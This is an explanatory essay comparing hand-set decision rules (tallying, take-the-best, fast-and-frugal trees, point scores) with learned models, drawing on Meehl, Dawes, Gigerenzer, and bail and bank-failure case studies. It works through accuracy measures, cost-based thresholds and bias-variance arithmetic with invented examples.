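# Simple behavioural rules versus learned models: when interpretable heuristics match complex models and when they fail

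## What counts as a hand-set rule and what counts as a learned model

Banks, hospitals, courts and shops use formulas to make many of their predictions, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, a prisoner will offend again or a customer will come back. A person can write the formula, or a procedure can derive it from past cases. Researchers in psychology, statistics and artificial intelligence have argued for decades about which source gives better predictions. The argument is hard for outsiders to follow, partly because "simple", "rule" and "algorithm" each have several meanings.

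A *hand-set rule* is a predictor, or a policy for choosing actions, whose inputs, directions and thresholds a person chose without fitting anything to the data at hand. "Treat a customer as lost after 90 days without a purchase" is a hand-set rule if someone picked the 90 from experience or convention. A *learned model* has parameters that a procedure fitted to data. If a program tries every cut-off from 1 to 365 days on last year's customers and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes, the result is a learned model with one parameter, even if the cut-off is again 90 days. The term also covers neural networks with billions of parameters.

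Days since the last purchase is a *cue*, a piece of information that a rule uses. To fit the cut-off, the program also needs *labels*, the recorded true outcomes, such as whether each customer returned. Fitting to few labels often leads to *overfitting*, where the model picks up accidental patterns in its data that do not recur in new cases. If all three lost customers in a small sample happen to have bought umbrellas, the model may treat buying an umbrella as a sign that a customer will leave. A shop that opened in a new country last week has no labels there yet, because nobody can know who will stay away for 90 days. It is in a *cold start*, the period after launch when few or no labelled cases from the new setting exist, but it can use a hand-set rule from the first day.

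Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, draws a similar distinction in older terms. A mechanical rule is any step-by-step procedure that turns data into a decision, and actuarial rules are the subset that work from the rates of past events. An eligibility rule for a tax credit is mechanical but not actuarial, because a legislature sets the income threshold rather than estimating it.

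Some rules are hard to classify as either hand-set or learned. *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, by Katsikopoulos and Canellas, describes the historian Allan Lichtman's "13 keys to the White House", a list of 13 true-or-false statements, nearly all about the party in power. If six or more are false, the rule predicts that the challenger will win the US presidency. Lichtman fixed the keys before the 1984 election, after studying the elections from 1860 to 1980. The rule looks hand-set, but Lichtman already knew the results of those 31 elections when he wrote it. Its fit to them is therefore weak evidence that it can predict new ones, and it could be tested on outcomes he had not seen only from 1984 on.

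### Training data, test data and four measures

Researchers routinely apply the same caution to learned models. *Training data* are the cases a procedure learns from, and *test data* are cases held back to check the result. Researchers typically make this split at random within one collection, as Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A good test result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model will work where customers or prices have changed.

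An example with ten invented customers shows how the common measures work. The three who left the shop had gone 200, 120 and 60 days without a purchase. The seven who stayed had gone 150, 100, 80, 40, 30, 20 and 10 days. The 90-day rule flags four customers, two of whom left.

*Accuracy* is the share of correct answers. The rule correctly identifies two leavers and five stayers, so its accuracy is 7 out of 10. A rule that predicts nobody will leave would also score 7 out of 10, which is why accuracy alone misleads when one outcome is rare.

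*F1* combines precision, the share of flagged customers who left (2 of 4), with recall, the share of leavers whom the rule flagged (2 of 3). It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.57 here. F1 excludes the stayers whom the rule correctly left unflagged. The rule that nobody leaves identifies no leavers, so its F1 is 0.

*AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Three leavers and seven stayers make 21 pairs. If the score is the number of days, the leaver scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. AUROC measures how well the score orders people and doesn't depend on the 90-day threshold, so a predictor can have a high AUROC and a badly chosen threshold.

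*Mean absolute error* suits predictions of an amount. If a shop expects three customers to spend 50, 20 and 0 euros and they spend 40, 25 and 15, the errors are 10, 5 and 15, and their mean is 10 euros.

### Readability is a separate question

A predictor can be transparent or opaque whether its numbers were set by hand or learned from data. It is *transparent* if a person can read all of it and work out its output for any case by hand. Lipton calls nearly the same property simulatability, meaning that a human can take the inputs and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time.

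| | Transparent | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Set by hand** | A parole score that counts 21 factors; an income threshold for a tax credit | A computer-configuration system with 6,200 rules |
| **Learned** | A two-variable equation for college grades; a three-question tree for bail decisions | A deep neural network; a network pretrained on many tables |

XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computer systems, had 6,200 rules. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported that it had grown to that size over seven years and that about half of its rules changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but its maintainers found it increasingly hard to change. Anyone with some training could presumably read a single rule, but working out what thousands of them would together do to a given order is a different task.

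Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not inherently readable, since an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) likewise excludes very large rule systems from the simulatable class but includes a single perceptron, a one-unit neural network that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. A proprietary algorithm can also prevent inspection, as in the Wisconsin case discussed by Katsikopoulos and Canellas, where Eric Loomis could not inspect the COMPAS risk score that the court had at his sentencing.

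Learned but transparent predictors are common, and people often mistake them for hand-set rules. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a procedure by Jung and colleagues called "select, regress, and round", which produces scoring rules that experts can apply in their heads. The weights come from a regression on past cases, although the finished score looks like one a committee might have agreed on.

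Bail decisions are a clearer example. Mandeep Dhami, a decision researcher, observed several hundred bail hearings in two London courts and looked for a formula that would reproduce the magistrates' decisions. One of the simplest candidates opposes bail unless the prosecution has granted it and neither the police nor an earlier court has imposed conditions. Rules like this, with three cues, matched 89% of decisions in new hearings, against 79% for formulas that weighted and added 25 cues. Katsikopoulos and Canellas rightly present this as a success for simple rules. The three-cue rules are still learned models, because Dhami calibrated every candidate on half of the hearings before testing it on the other half. Their labels are the magistrates' decisions, so the 89% measures how well the rules imitate a court, not how well they predict which defendants would have failed to appear.

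Many reports that "simple beats complex" have this structure. *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (Souza and Mehta, 2026) compares linear pipelines with large neural networks pretrained on gene-expression data. The linear pipelines matched or nearly matched the best results on several benchmarks, and did better than the networks on cell types and organisms absent from the training data. *Can AI be Easy?* (2026) lists similar findings from software engineering, where the published lead of a heavy method shrank once someone tested it against a carefully built simple baseline. One example compares deep learning with support vector machines, an older and lighter kind of learned classifier. The more complex model can also do better. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3, a pretrained network that predicts on a new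 table from the labelled rows shown to it, had a higher average AUROC than logistic regression on all 14 loan-default datasets.

In each of these comparisons, both models learned their parameters from data. A win for the linear model shows that a small learned model can be enough, but it leaves open whether a person could have written an equally good rule beforehand. It also doesn't help someone in a cold start, who cannot fit a linear model either. Large benchmarks of interpretable methods have the same limit. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such methods on 216 datasets, and all 16 learn from data.

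When hand-set rules appear in such work, they may serve only as a floor. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) measures a simple baseline by the fraction of deep learning's gain over a "trivial predictor" that the baseline recovers. If the trivial predictor has an AUROC of 0.50, the baseline 0.74 and the deep network 0.80, the baseline recovers 0.24/0.30, or 80%. A trivial predictor may be a fixed rule with no fitted parameters, or a constant such as the most common class in the training data, which is strictly speaking a learned model with one parameter. This definition suits the paper's purpose, but a well-chosen hand-set rule may perform well above that floor, and the final ratio would not show it.

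### Meehl's finding

Psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* still shapes what people expect from rules and models. Meehl asked whether an expert who weighs the facts about a person in his head predicts better than a formula that combines the same facts. As Recht stresses, Meehl confined the question to problems with a short list of possible outcomes and a fixed set of recorded data.

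The earliest study in Meehl's 1954 book dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each Illinois parolee, such as age, type of offence and previous record, were favourable. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's account, which also compares the count with two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were right in 85% and 80% of their predictions of success, against 76% for the count, and in 30% and 51% of their predictions of failure, against 69% for the count. Recht gives different figures for the count, 86% for success and 51% for failure, so the exact margin is uncertain. The psychiatrists also had an advantage because they could set doubtful cases aside, while the count covered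 everyone.

Meehl found between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on how strict the inclusion criteria are. In all but one, the mechanical prediction was about as good as the expert's or better. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) argued that even the exception rested on a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. They also reported that, of 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out roughly even and 8 favoured the expert. They counted a result as a clear win if the gap was about as large as 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies, the experts had more information than the formula. Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, where mechanical prediction had an average advantage of about 10%.

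This is strong evidence for formulas over unaided experts but much weaker evidence about hand-set rules, because "mechanical" covers both hand-set rules and learned models. Burgess's count was hand-set. Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting the outcome of electroshock therapy was also hand-set, with 30 items whose weights she assigned by judgement from earlier studies. It identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52%. But a 1943 study by Sarbin predicted college grades with a two-variable regression fitted to an earlier group of students. Among the studies with several variables, Meehl counted seven that used properly fitted weights and eight that used judged or otherwise non-optimal ones. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* notes that many of the winning formulas only counted factors for and against, and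 that the most complicated were regressions. Grove and Meehl found that fitted linear weights gave the best results and that unweighted sums seemed to do less well, though their comparison mixes very different tasks.

Recht offers an explanation for the experts' losses. In a group of people whose recorded data are identical, the outcome occurs for some share *q*. If the contest uses the Brier score, which penalises a predicted probability *p* by (*p* − *y*)² when the outcome *y* is 0 or 1, the best single prediction for everyone in the group is *p* = *q*. If three in ten reoffend, predicting 0.3 gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, while predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. Once both sides agree to judge by averages, whoever comes closest to the group rates has the advantage, and past rates are a good guide to them as long as the future resembles the past.

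An expert can still predict better by noticing a fact missing from the record. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. The argument from averages also supports learned rates more directly than hand-set counts, because a count does well only if its author guessed correctly which groups have the higher rates.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), drawing on 70 years of AI research, that general methods that exploit computing power eventually overtake methods that build in human knowledge. This seems to leave little room for rules written by people. Sutton's reason is that computing gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed, so adding their own knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system. Adding knowledge does help at first, but then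 progress levels off, and a breakthrough comes from search or learning on a larger scale.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search and only a little learning beat the world chess champion. Similar progress in Go came about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later widened the gap. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features, although Sutton notes that the networks keep a few built-in ideas, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

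Sutton and Meehl do not contradict each other, because they made different comparisons. Meehl compared formulas with experts, and the formulas that could beat experts included hand-set counts. Sutton compared hand-coded knowledge with search and learning, and the hand-coded systems that lost were elaborate research systems, closer to XCON than to a count of 21 factors. Neither of them tested a short hand-set rule against a modern learned model on the same cases. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, grants that computing power plus general methods keeps winning, and asks for which problems this is true. Sutton's examples suggest that the amount of available data is part of the answer, since the Go programs could generate as many games as they could use through self-play and speech recognition had huge training sets, while a counselling office with the records of a few hundred students has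 neither advantage.

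## How to write a rule by hand

Writing a rule by hand takes five decisions: what outcome to predict and what to do about it, which cues to use, whether each cue makes the outcome more or less likely, how to combine the cues, and how strong they must be before someone acts. Suppose an online newspaper that launched last week wants to predict which new subscribers will cancel within a month. It could make all five decisions today, even though it has no past subscribers to learn from.

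The outcome needs a definition that someone can check later, such as "cancels within 30 days of signing up". The action here is a phone call on day eight to help the subscriber with any problems. Choosing the action early narrows the list of cues, because the newspaper can use only what it knows by day eight.

People who skip this step can argue about solutions before they agree on the aim. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties groups objected. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), describes how two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, settled the dispute. They asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and got three criteria: stopping a person from firing back, a low risk of serious injury and a low risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then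 rated the bullets on each criterion. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally, without fitting any part of the rule to data. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it.

The cues should come from people who know the field. Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival.

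The newspaper's staff might suggest four cues (a language model could draft a similar list), each worded so that "yes" points towards cancelling:

- Renewal off: the subscriber has switched off automatic renewal.
- Idle: the subscriber has not opened the newspaper since signing up.
- Complaint: the subscriber has complained to customer support.
- Discount: the subscriber joined through a discount offer.

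A cue is most useful if it shifts the prediction in the same direction whatever the other cues are. "Contacted support" would be a poor choice, since a reader who asks how to print the crossword is probably keen, whereas "complained" has a clearer direction. Numerical cues also need a common scale. In Dawes's university admissions example, serious applicants' exam scores ran from 500 to 800 and their grade averages from 3.0 to 4.0, so adding the raw figures would make the grades irrelevant. Converting numerical cues to yes-or-no cues avoids this problem, but someone then has to choose a cut-off for each.

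### Five forms for the same four cues

A *single-cue rule* uses one cue and ignores the others. For example, the newspaper could phone everyone who has switched off renewal. The 90-day rule for lost customers, which marketing researchers call a hiatus rule, is also a single-cue rule.

*Tallying* counts the cues for and against an outcome, weighting them equally. Here all four cues are worded as signs of cancelling, so the newspaper counts the "yes" answers and calls anyone with two or more.

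*Take-the-best* chooses between two cases, for instance when the staff have time for one more call and two subscribers are left. The rule's author ranks the cues by reliability, say renewal off, idle, complaint, discount. The staff go down the list to the first cue on which the two subscribers differ, call the one with the "yes", and ignore the rest. If the subscribers don't differ on any cue, the staff pick one at random.

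A *fast-and-frugal tree* is a short list of yes-or-no questions in which every question can end in a decision. The first question in the newspaper's tree is whether renewal is off. If it is, the subscriber gets a call. If not, the next question is whether the subscriber has been idle. Subscribers who have been reading get no call, and idle ones get a call only if they have complained. This tree leaves out the discount.

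A *point score* gives each sign a small whole number of points and adds them up. Renewal off might count for 3 points, idle for 2, and complaint and discount for 1 each, with a call if the total is 3 or more. Hospital wards use a point score called NEWS to spot patients whose condition is getting worse.

Three invented subscribers show how the forms can give different results. Ana has switched off renewal but shows no other sign. Ben joined at a discount, has been idle and has complained. Chloe joined at a discount and has been idle.

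| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single cue** (renewal off) | Call | No call | No call |
| **Tallying** (2 or more) | No call (1) | Call (3) | Call (2) |
| **Take-the-best** (order of risk) | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| **Fast-and-frugal tree** | Call | Call | No call |
| **Point score** (3 or more) | Call (3) | Call (4) | Call (3) |

Take-the-best ranks Ana first and tallying ranks her last, because only tallying lets several weak cues outweigh a strong one. A point score can reproduce either rule. It is a tally if every cue gets 1 point. If the cues get 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, each cue outweighs all the cues below it combined, so the score ranks every pair as take-the-best does.

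The choice of form therefore depends on how much the rule's author thinks the cues differ in importance. Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017), in *FFTrees*, a paper about software for building fast-and-frugal trees, explain that trees are a poor fit when ten cues each predict a little but their sum predicts well. If the top few cues matter much more than the rest, a tree can do well using only those. In Ana's case, the newspaper has to decide whether someone who reads every day but has switched off renewal is about to leave.

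### Setting the threshold from the costs

The threshold depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let *p* be the probability that a subscriber will cancel. A false alarm, which is a call to someone who would have stayed anyway, costs C_fp. A miss, which is no call to someone who cancels, costs C_fn. The expected cost of calling is (1 − *p*) × C_fp, and the expected cost of not calling is *p* × C_fn. Calling is cheaper when

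(1 − *p*) × C_fp < *p* × C_fn.

Adding *p* × C_fp to both sides gives C_fp < *p* × (C_fp + C_fn), so the newspaper should call when

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

Suppose a call takes 10 euros of staff time and persuades one in three would-be cancellers to stay, and each subscriber kept is worth 150 euros. Calling a would-be canceller then brings in 50 euros on average and costs 10, so a miss costs 40 euros, much less than the 150 euros a subscriber is worth. A false alarm costs 10 euros. The threshold is 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, so the newspaper should call many people who will probably stay. If calls persuaded nobody, there would be no reason to call, however accurate the predictions were.

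A tally does not give a probability, so its author has to estimate one by judgement. If the author expects more than two out of ten subscribers with exactly two signs to cancel, two signs are enough for a call. Once a few hundred subscribers have completed their first month, the newspaper can check that guess by counting how many of those with two signs cancelled.

The direction of a tree's exits has the same effect as a threshold. Phillips and colleagues explain that a tree whose early exits all lead to an alarm catches most of the true cases but raises many false alarms, while one whose early exits all lead to an all-clear raises few false alarms but misses many true cases. If the newspaper changed its second question so that every idle subscriber got a call, Chloe would get one too, which would make sense if calls were cheap.

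### How much the weights matter

Dawes's best-known result suggests that the sizes of guessed weights, such as 3, 2, 1 and 1 points, matter much less than their directions. He and his colleague Corrigan took five sets of predictions and put the cues on a common scale, which requires each cue's average and spread but no outcomes. They fixed the direction of every cue by judgement, then drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each set. They also tried equal weights. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 would be perfect. Two of the five sets concern the same Illinois grades, predicted by two groups of judges.

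| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 90 Illinois students | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

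Even random weights did at least as well as the average judge. Equal weights beat the fitted regression for both groups of students, but regression was clearly better for the 861 patients. The equal-weight formulas are entirely set by hand, since people chose the cues, their directions and their weights.

Formulas with different positive weights tend to give similar results. If X and Y are two uncorrelated cues on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Getting a cue's direction wrong does far more damage, since X + Y and X − Y have a correlation of zero. So a rule author's time is better spent checking that complaints precede cancellations than deciding whether a complaint should count 1 point or 2.

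### Deciding on a single cue

Take-the-best discards even more information than equal weights do, because it uses no cue ranked below the deciding one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested it on predicting which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They used all 83 cities with more than 100,000 people, which make 3,403 pairs, and nine yes-or-no cues. They ranked the cues by *validity*, the share of pairs a cue gets right among the pairs it separates. Having a football team in the top league separates 30% of pairs and is right for 87% of those. Being the national capital is always right but separates only 2% of pairs.

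The contestants were simulated people who recognised some of the cities and knew some facts about them. If they recognised only one city in a pair, they chose it; otherwise they went through the cues in order. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best was right in 65.8% of pairs, multiple regression in 65.7% and tallying in 65.6%. Take-the-best used an average of 5.9 of the 20 possible pieces of information per pair. Two other linear rules scored only about 62% because they subtracted points for every "no", so they often ranked an unrecognised city above a recognised one with many "no" answers.

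This result is weaker evidence for hand-set rules than it seems. Gigerenzer and Goldstein computed the order of the nine cues by checking them against 3,403 pairs of the same 83 cities, and they fitted the regression to those cities' true populations. They held no cities back for testing. Fitting known cases should favour regression, which has more numbers to adjust, so it is impressive that take-the-best kept up. But someone writing a rule from memory could not have known the exact cue order. The Minimalist, a variant that tries the cues in random order and needs only their directions, is closer to what that person could do. It was right in 64.7% of pairs, about one percentage point below take-the-best, although the gap grew to about four points for people who knew every fact. In this task at least, putting good cues in a bad order reduced accuracy only slightly.

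### Trees in hospitals and banks

Take-the-best ranks pairs, but a doctor usually decides about one patient at a time, and fast-and-frugal trees suit that kind of decision. In the best-known example, Green and Mehr (1997) designed a tree for choosing between the coronary care unit and a regular hospital bed. A patient whose electrocardiogram shows a certain change in the ST segment goes straight to coronary care. Among the others, those whose main complaint is not chest pain get a regular bed. Patients with chest pain go to coronary care if they have any one of a few other risk factors. Green and Mehr took their cues from an existing instrument based on logistic regression, so the rule relied partly on past data.

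*Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction* cites Green and Mehr among several studies in which such trees were more accurate than both doctors' judgement and more complex models. It also describes a tree much closer to a pure hand-set rule, built from what doctors in Tübingen said about admitting Covid patients. The tree combines three features, including low blood pressure and an oxygen saturation below 90%, or 85% for some doctors. The doctors based the oxygen cut-off on shared experience.

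Phillips and colleagues ran a broader comparison on ten public datasets, with between 68 and 17,895 cases each, on subjects from heart disease to credit. They split each dataset in half at random 100 times, built the models on one half and tested them on the other. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a model classifies correctly. Fast-and-frugal trees averaged 0.83, as did regularised logistic regression and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Support vector machines averaged 0.86, but only on eight datasets, because the software crashed on the other two. The fast-and-frugal trees averaged 0.85 on those eight. They used fewer than two cues per case.

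The software chose the cues, cut-offs, order and exits of those trees from the training half, so the comparison did not test hand-set trees. A person might improve on the software's choices. Its heart disease tree uses a scan costing about $103 before the type of chest pain, which costs $1 to establish and is about as accurate. Phillips and colleagues expect that swapping the two would save a lot of money and lose little accuracy. The software can also test a tree that a user has written out in words, so the user can compare a hand-set tree with a fitted one.

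A Bank of England paper, *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), mixes judgement and data more evenly. It covers 116 large banks, 42 of which failed between 2007 and 2009. The tree gives a red flag to any bank whose *leverage ratio*, its core capital as a share of total assets, is below 4.1%. It also red-flags any remaining bank whose market value is below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets. Banks that pass both tests get a green flag if they have borrowed less than $177 billion from wholesale markets (financial institutions and investors other than ordinary savers). The rest get a red flag if their retail loans exceed 1.4 times their retail deposits, and a green one otherwise.

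UBS, with a leverage ratio of 1.7%, gets a red flag at the first question, although it looked healthy on two of the later cues. A regression would have weighed those strengths against the low leverage ratio and might have given a weaker warning. Wachovia passes the capital tests and, despite heavy wholesale borrowing, gets a green flag because its loans were only 1.21 times its deposits. It failed partly because of its subprime lending, which is not among the cues.

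The analysts chose four of the five indicators that had best separated failed banks from survivors, and they took the cut-offs from the same data. They used economic reasoning to choose the order of the questions and the exits. On the banks used to build it, the tree flagged 82% of the failures and 50% of the survivors. The leverage ratio alone flagged 74% of the failures and 35% of the survivors, which is better if the two rates count equally. The full tree is better only if catching another 1% of the failing banks is worth wrongly flagging nearly another 2% of the sound ones. The paper's other argument for keeping four questions is that a single indicator is easier for banks to game and can miss risks that build up elsewhere.

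The analysts also compared trees with logistic regression on the same indicators, using 1,000 random splits of the banks. With all four indicators, regression did better than trees built by an algorithm. Without the wholesale borrowing indicator, the algorithm's trees tended to do better. The tree that people had ordered by judgement slightly beat the algorithm's trees in both cases. This is encouraging for human judgement, although the people who ordered the questions already knew how the crisis had gone.

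### Letting data choose the cues and weights

An author who has plenty of past cases can let data do more of the work by using select, regress and round, the procedure mentioned earlier. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, set out its three steps. In the select step, a program adds cues one at a time, always taking the one that most improves the fit, until it has a set number. In the regress step, it fits a logistic regression to those cues alone, with a penalty that shrinks weak weights towards zero. In the round step, it turns each fitted weight β_j into points:

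points_j = round(*M* × β_j / largest |β|),

where *M* is the highest number of points allowed. If *M* is 3 and the newspaper's regression gave weights of 1.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the points would be 3, 2, 1 and 1. A weight of 0.2 would round to zero, and that cue would drop out.

On 21 public datasets, scores that used at most five cues, each worth up to 3 points for or against, had an average AUROC of 0.87. That was about as good as logistic regression using every available cue, an average of 20. Random forests reached 0.92. The team had chosen problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve, so the result does not extend to tasks such as recognising images.

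Jung and colleagues account for the small loss by treating simplification as random noise added to the full model's scores. Suppose those scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for positive cases and one for negative cases. If the full model's AUROC is A, the simple score's AUROC is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) / √(1 + γ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within each group. Across the 21 datasets γ averaged 0.22, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.88.

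The team's main case is bail in a large American city, where judges decide whether to release a defendant without bail before trial. A first version of the score used five cues, including unstable housing, which may well predict missed court dates but would count against poorer defendants. After discussions with experts at the prosecutor's office, the team kept only age and earlier missed court dates, and used data to set the points for each. Defendants get 3 points if they are under 21, 2 up to the age of 30, 1 up to 50 and none after that. One missed date adds 2 points, and two or more add 3. Anyone with 3 points or fewer goes free without bail. A 25-year-old with one missed date has 4 points and faces bail, while a 40-year-old with the same record has 3 and does not.

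Among released defendants with 3 points, 20% missed a court date. The cost formula supports releasing them only if a missed date is at most four times as bad as needless bail. Every threshold implies such a ratio, though committees rarely state it.

The team fitted the score on about a third of its 165,000 cases and evaluated it on the rest. The judges had released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants missed a court date. The team estimates that under the two-cue score, 79% would be released without bail and 13.0% would miss a court date, so a third fewer people would face bail. A random forest with 64 cues did almost exactly as well.

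These are estimates, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who faced bail would have come back without it. Where the score and the judge disagreed, the team used a statistical model to estimate the missing outcome. Judges may also have noticed things about a defendant that the records omit, so the team tested the effect of a hidden trait that doubles the odds of release and doubles or halves the odds of a missed court date. The estimate typically moved by only half a percentage point. The result is therefore fairly robust, though the study did not include a trial in which judges used the score.

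Select, regress and round also needs labels. Jung and colleagues had tens of thousands for bail. They leave open how well their simple rules would work with little training data, and note that complex methods struggle there too.

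## Why a simple rule can beat a model fitted to few examples

A fitted model's weights vary slightly with the sample of past cases used to fit it. This variation hardly matters with thousands of cases, but with fifteen it can make the model predict worse than a rule with no fitted weights, even if the rule's author knows it is somewhat wrong.

Statisticians describe this trade-off by splitting a method's expected squared error into three parts:

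expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

*Noise* is variation in the outcome that the cues cannot predict. The other two parts depend on the predictions the method would make if it were fitted many times, each time to a new sample of the same size. *Bias* is the gap between the average of these predictions and the true average outcome for cases with the same cues. *Variance* measures how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. A hand-set rule does not change with the sample, so its variance is zero and its only avoidable error is bias.

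Suppose the online newspaper wants to predict how many minutes each subscriber will read next week, using four numerical cues. Even a perfect formula would typically be off by 10 minutes, so the noise is 10² = 100. An editor's hand-set formula has an average squared bias of 20, which means that it typically misses the true average by about 4.5 minutes. The rival is an ordinary linear regression. To give it every chance, assume that the true relation is linear, so the regression has no bias. If the cues follow bell curves with known averages, a regression that fits *k* weights to *n* subscribers has a variance of

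noise × *k* / (*n* − *k* − 1),

which for four cues is 400/(*n* − 5).

| Labelled subscribers | Method | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Hand-set formula | 20 | 0 | 100 | 120 |
| 15 | Regression | 0 | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| 45 | Hand-set formula | 20 | 0 | 100 | 120 |
| 45 | Regression | 0 | 10 | 100 | 110 |

The two methods tie when 400/(*n* − 5) = 20, at 25 subscribers. In general the crossing point is

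*n* = *k* + 1 + *k* × noise / bias².

With twice as many cues, the regression would overtake the editor at 49 labelled subscribers instead of 25. With twice as much noise, it would do so at 45. A better editor, with a squared bias of 5, would stay ahead until the newspaper had 85 labelled subscribers. If the true relation were not linear, the regression would also be biased, and it would overtake the editor later or not at all.

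A less flexible fitted model can also beat a more flexible one when examples are few. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) fitted polynomials to London's daily temperatures in 2000, using random samples of 30 days. A polynomial of higher degree can bend more often. Each increase in degree improved the fit to the sampled days, but polynomials of degree 4 predicted the other days best. Gigerenzer and Brighton then invented a place whose true temperature curve had degree 3. Polynomials of degree 2 predicted its temperatures better than those of degree 10, even though only the latter can match the true curve.

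The most flexible method records every combination of cues and predicts whatever happened to earlier cases with the same combination. With unlimited data, no other method using those cues could beat it. But ten yes-or-no cues have 1,024 combinations, and for many of them a hospital may have seen only one or two patients. Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon (2017), in *Integrating and testing natural frequencies, naïve Bayes, and fast-and-frugal trees*, tested this method on new cases in 11 medical data sets. Fast-and-frugal trees generally beat it, and so did naive Bayes, which treats the cues as independent of one another once the outcome is known.

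### Learning a cue's direction

Researchers who test tallying and take-the-best usually learn each cue's direction from training cases and, for take-the-best, the order of the cues as well, so these rules have some variance too. Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, worked out how much this variance reduces their accuracy.

Take a cue that points to the right option in a share *p* of the pairs it separates, where *p* is above one half. An *informative example* is a training pair whose members differ both on the cue and on the outcome. The procedure looks at *n* informative examples, adopts the direction that was right more often and tosses a coin if there is a tie. For an odd *n*, the chance of adopting the right direction is the chance that more than half of the examples point the right way:

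e₁ = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every *j* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* examples out of *n*. On a new pair, the cue is right with probability *p* if the procedure got the direction right, and with probability 1 − *p* if it got it wrong. The chance of a correct decision is therefore

e₂ = *p* × e₁ + (1 − *p*) × (1 − e₁).

With *p* = 0.7 and three examples, the probability of learning the right direction, e₁, is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. The probability of a correct prediction, e₂, is then 0.7 × 0.784 + 0.3 × 0.216, or about 0.614. Someone who knew the direction in advance would be right 70% of the time. With only one example, e₂ is 0.58. A second example doesn't improve it, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie.

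The formula for e₂ can also be written as *p* − (2*p* − 1) × (1 − e₁), which shows why the loss stays small. The loss is the drop in accuracy from using the cue in the wrong direction, 2*p* − 1, multiplied by the probability of doing so, 1 − e₁. If a cue is right 95% of the time, using it in the wrong direction lowers accuracy by 90 percentage points, but one example reveals the right direction with 95% probability. If a cue is right 55% of the time, one example reveals the right direction with only 55% probability, but a wrong direction lowers accuracy by only 10 points. The expected loss after one example is 4.5 percentage points in both cases, and it is larger for cues in between. Relative to the cue's maximum accuracy, the loss is greatest when *p* is about 0.71, where one example yields 83% of that maximum.

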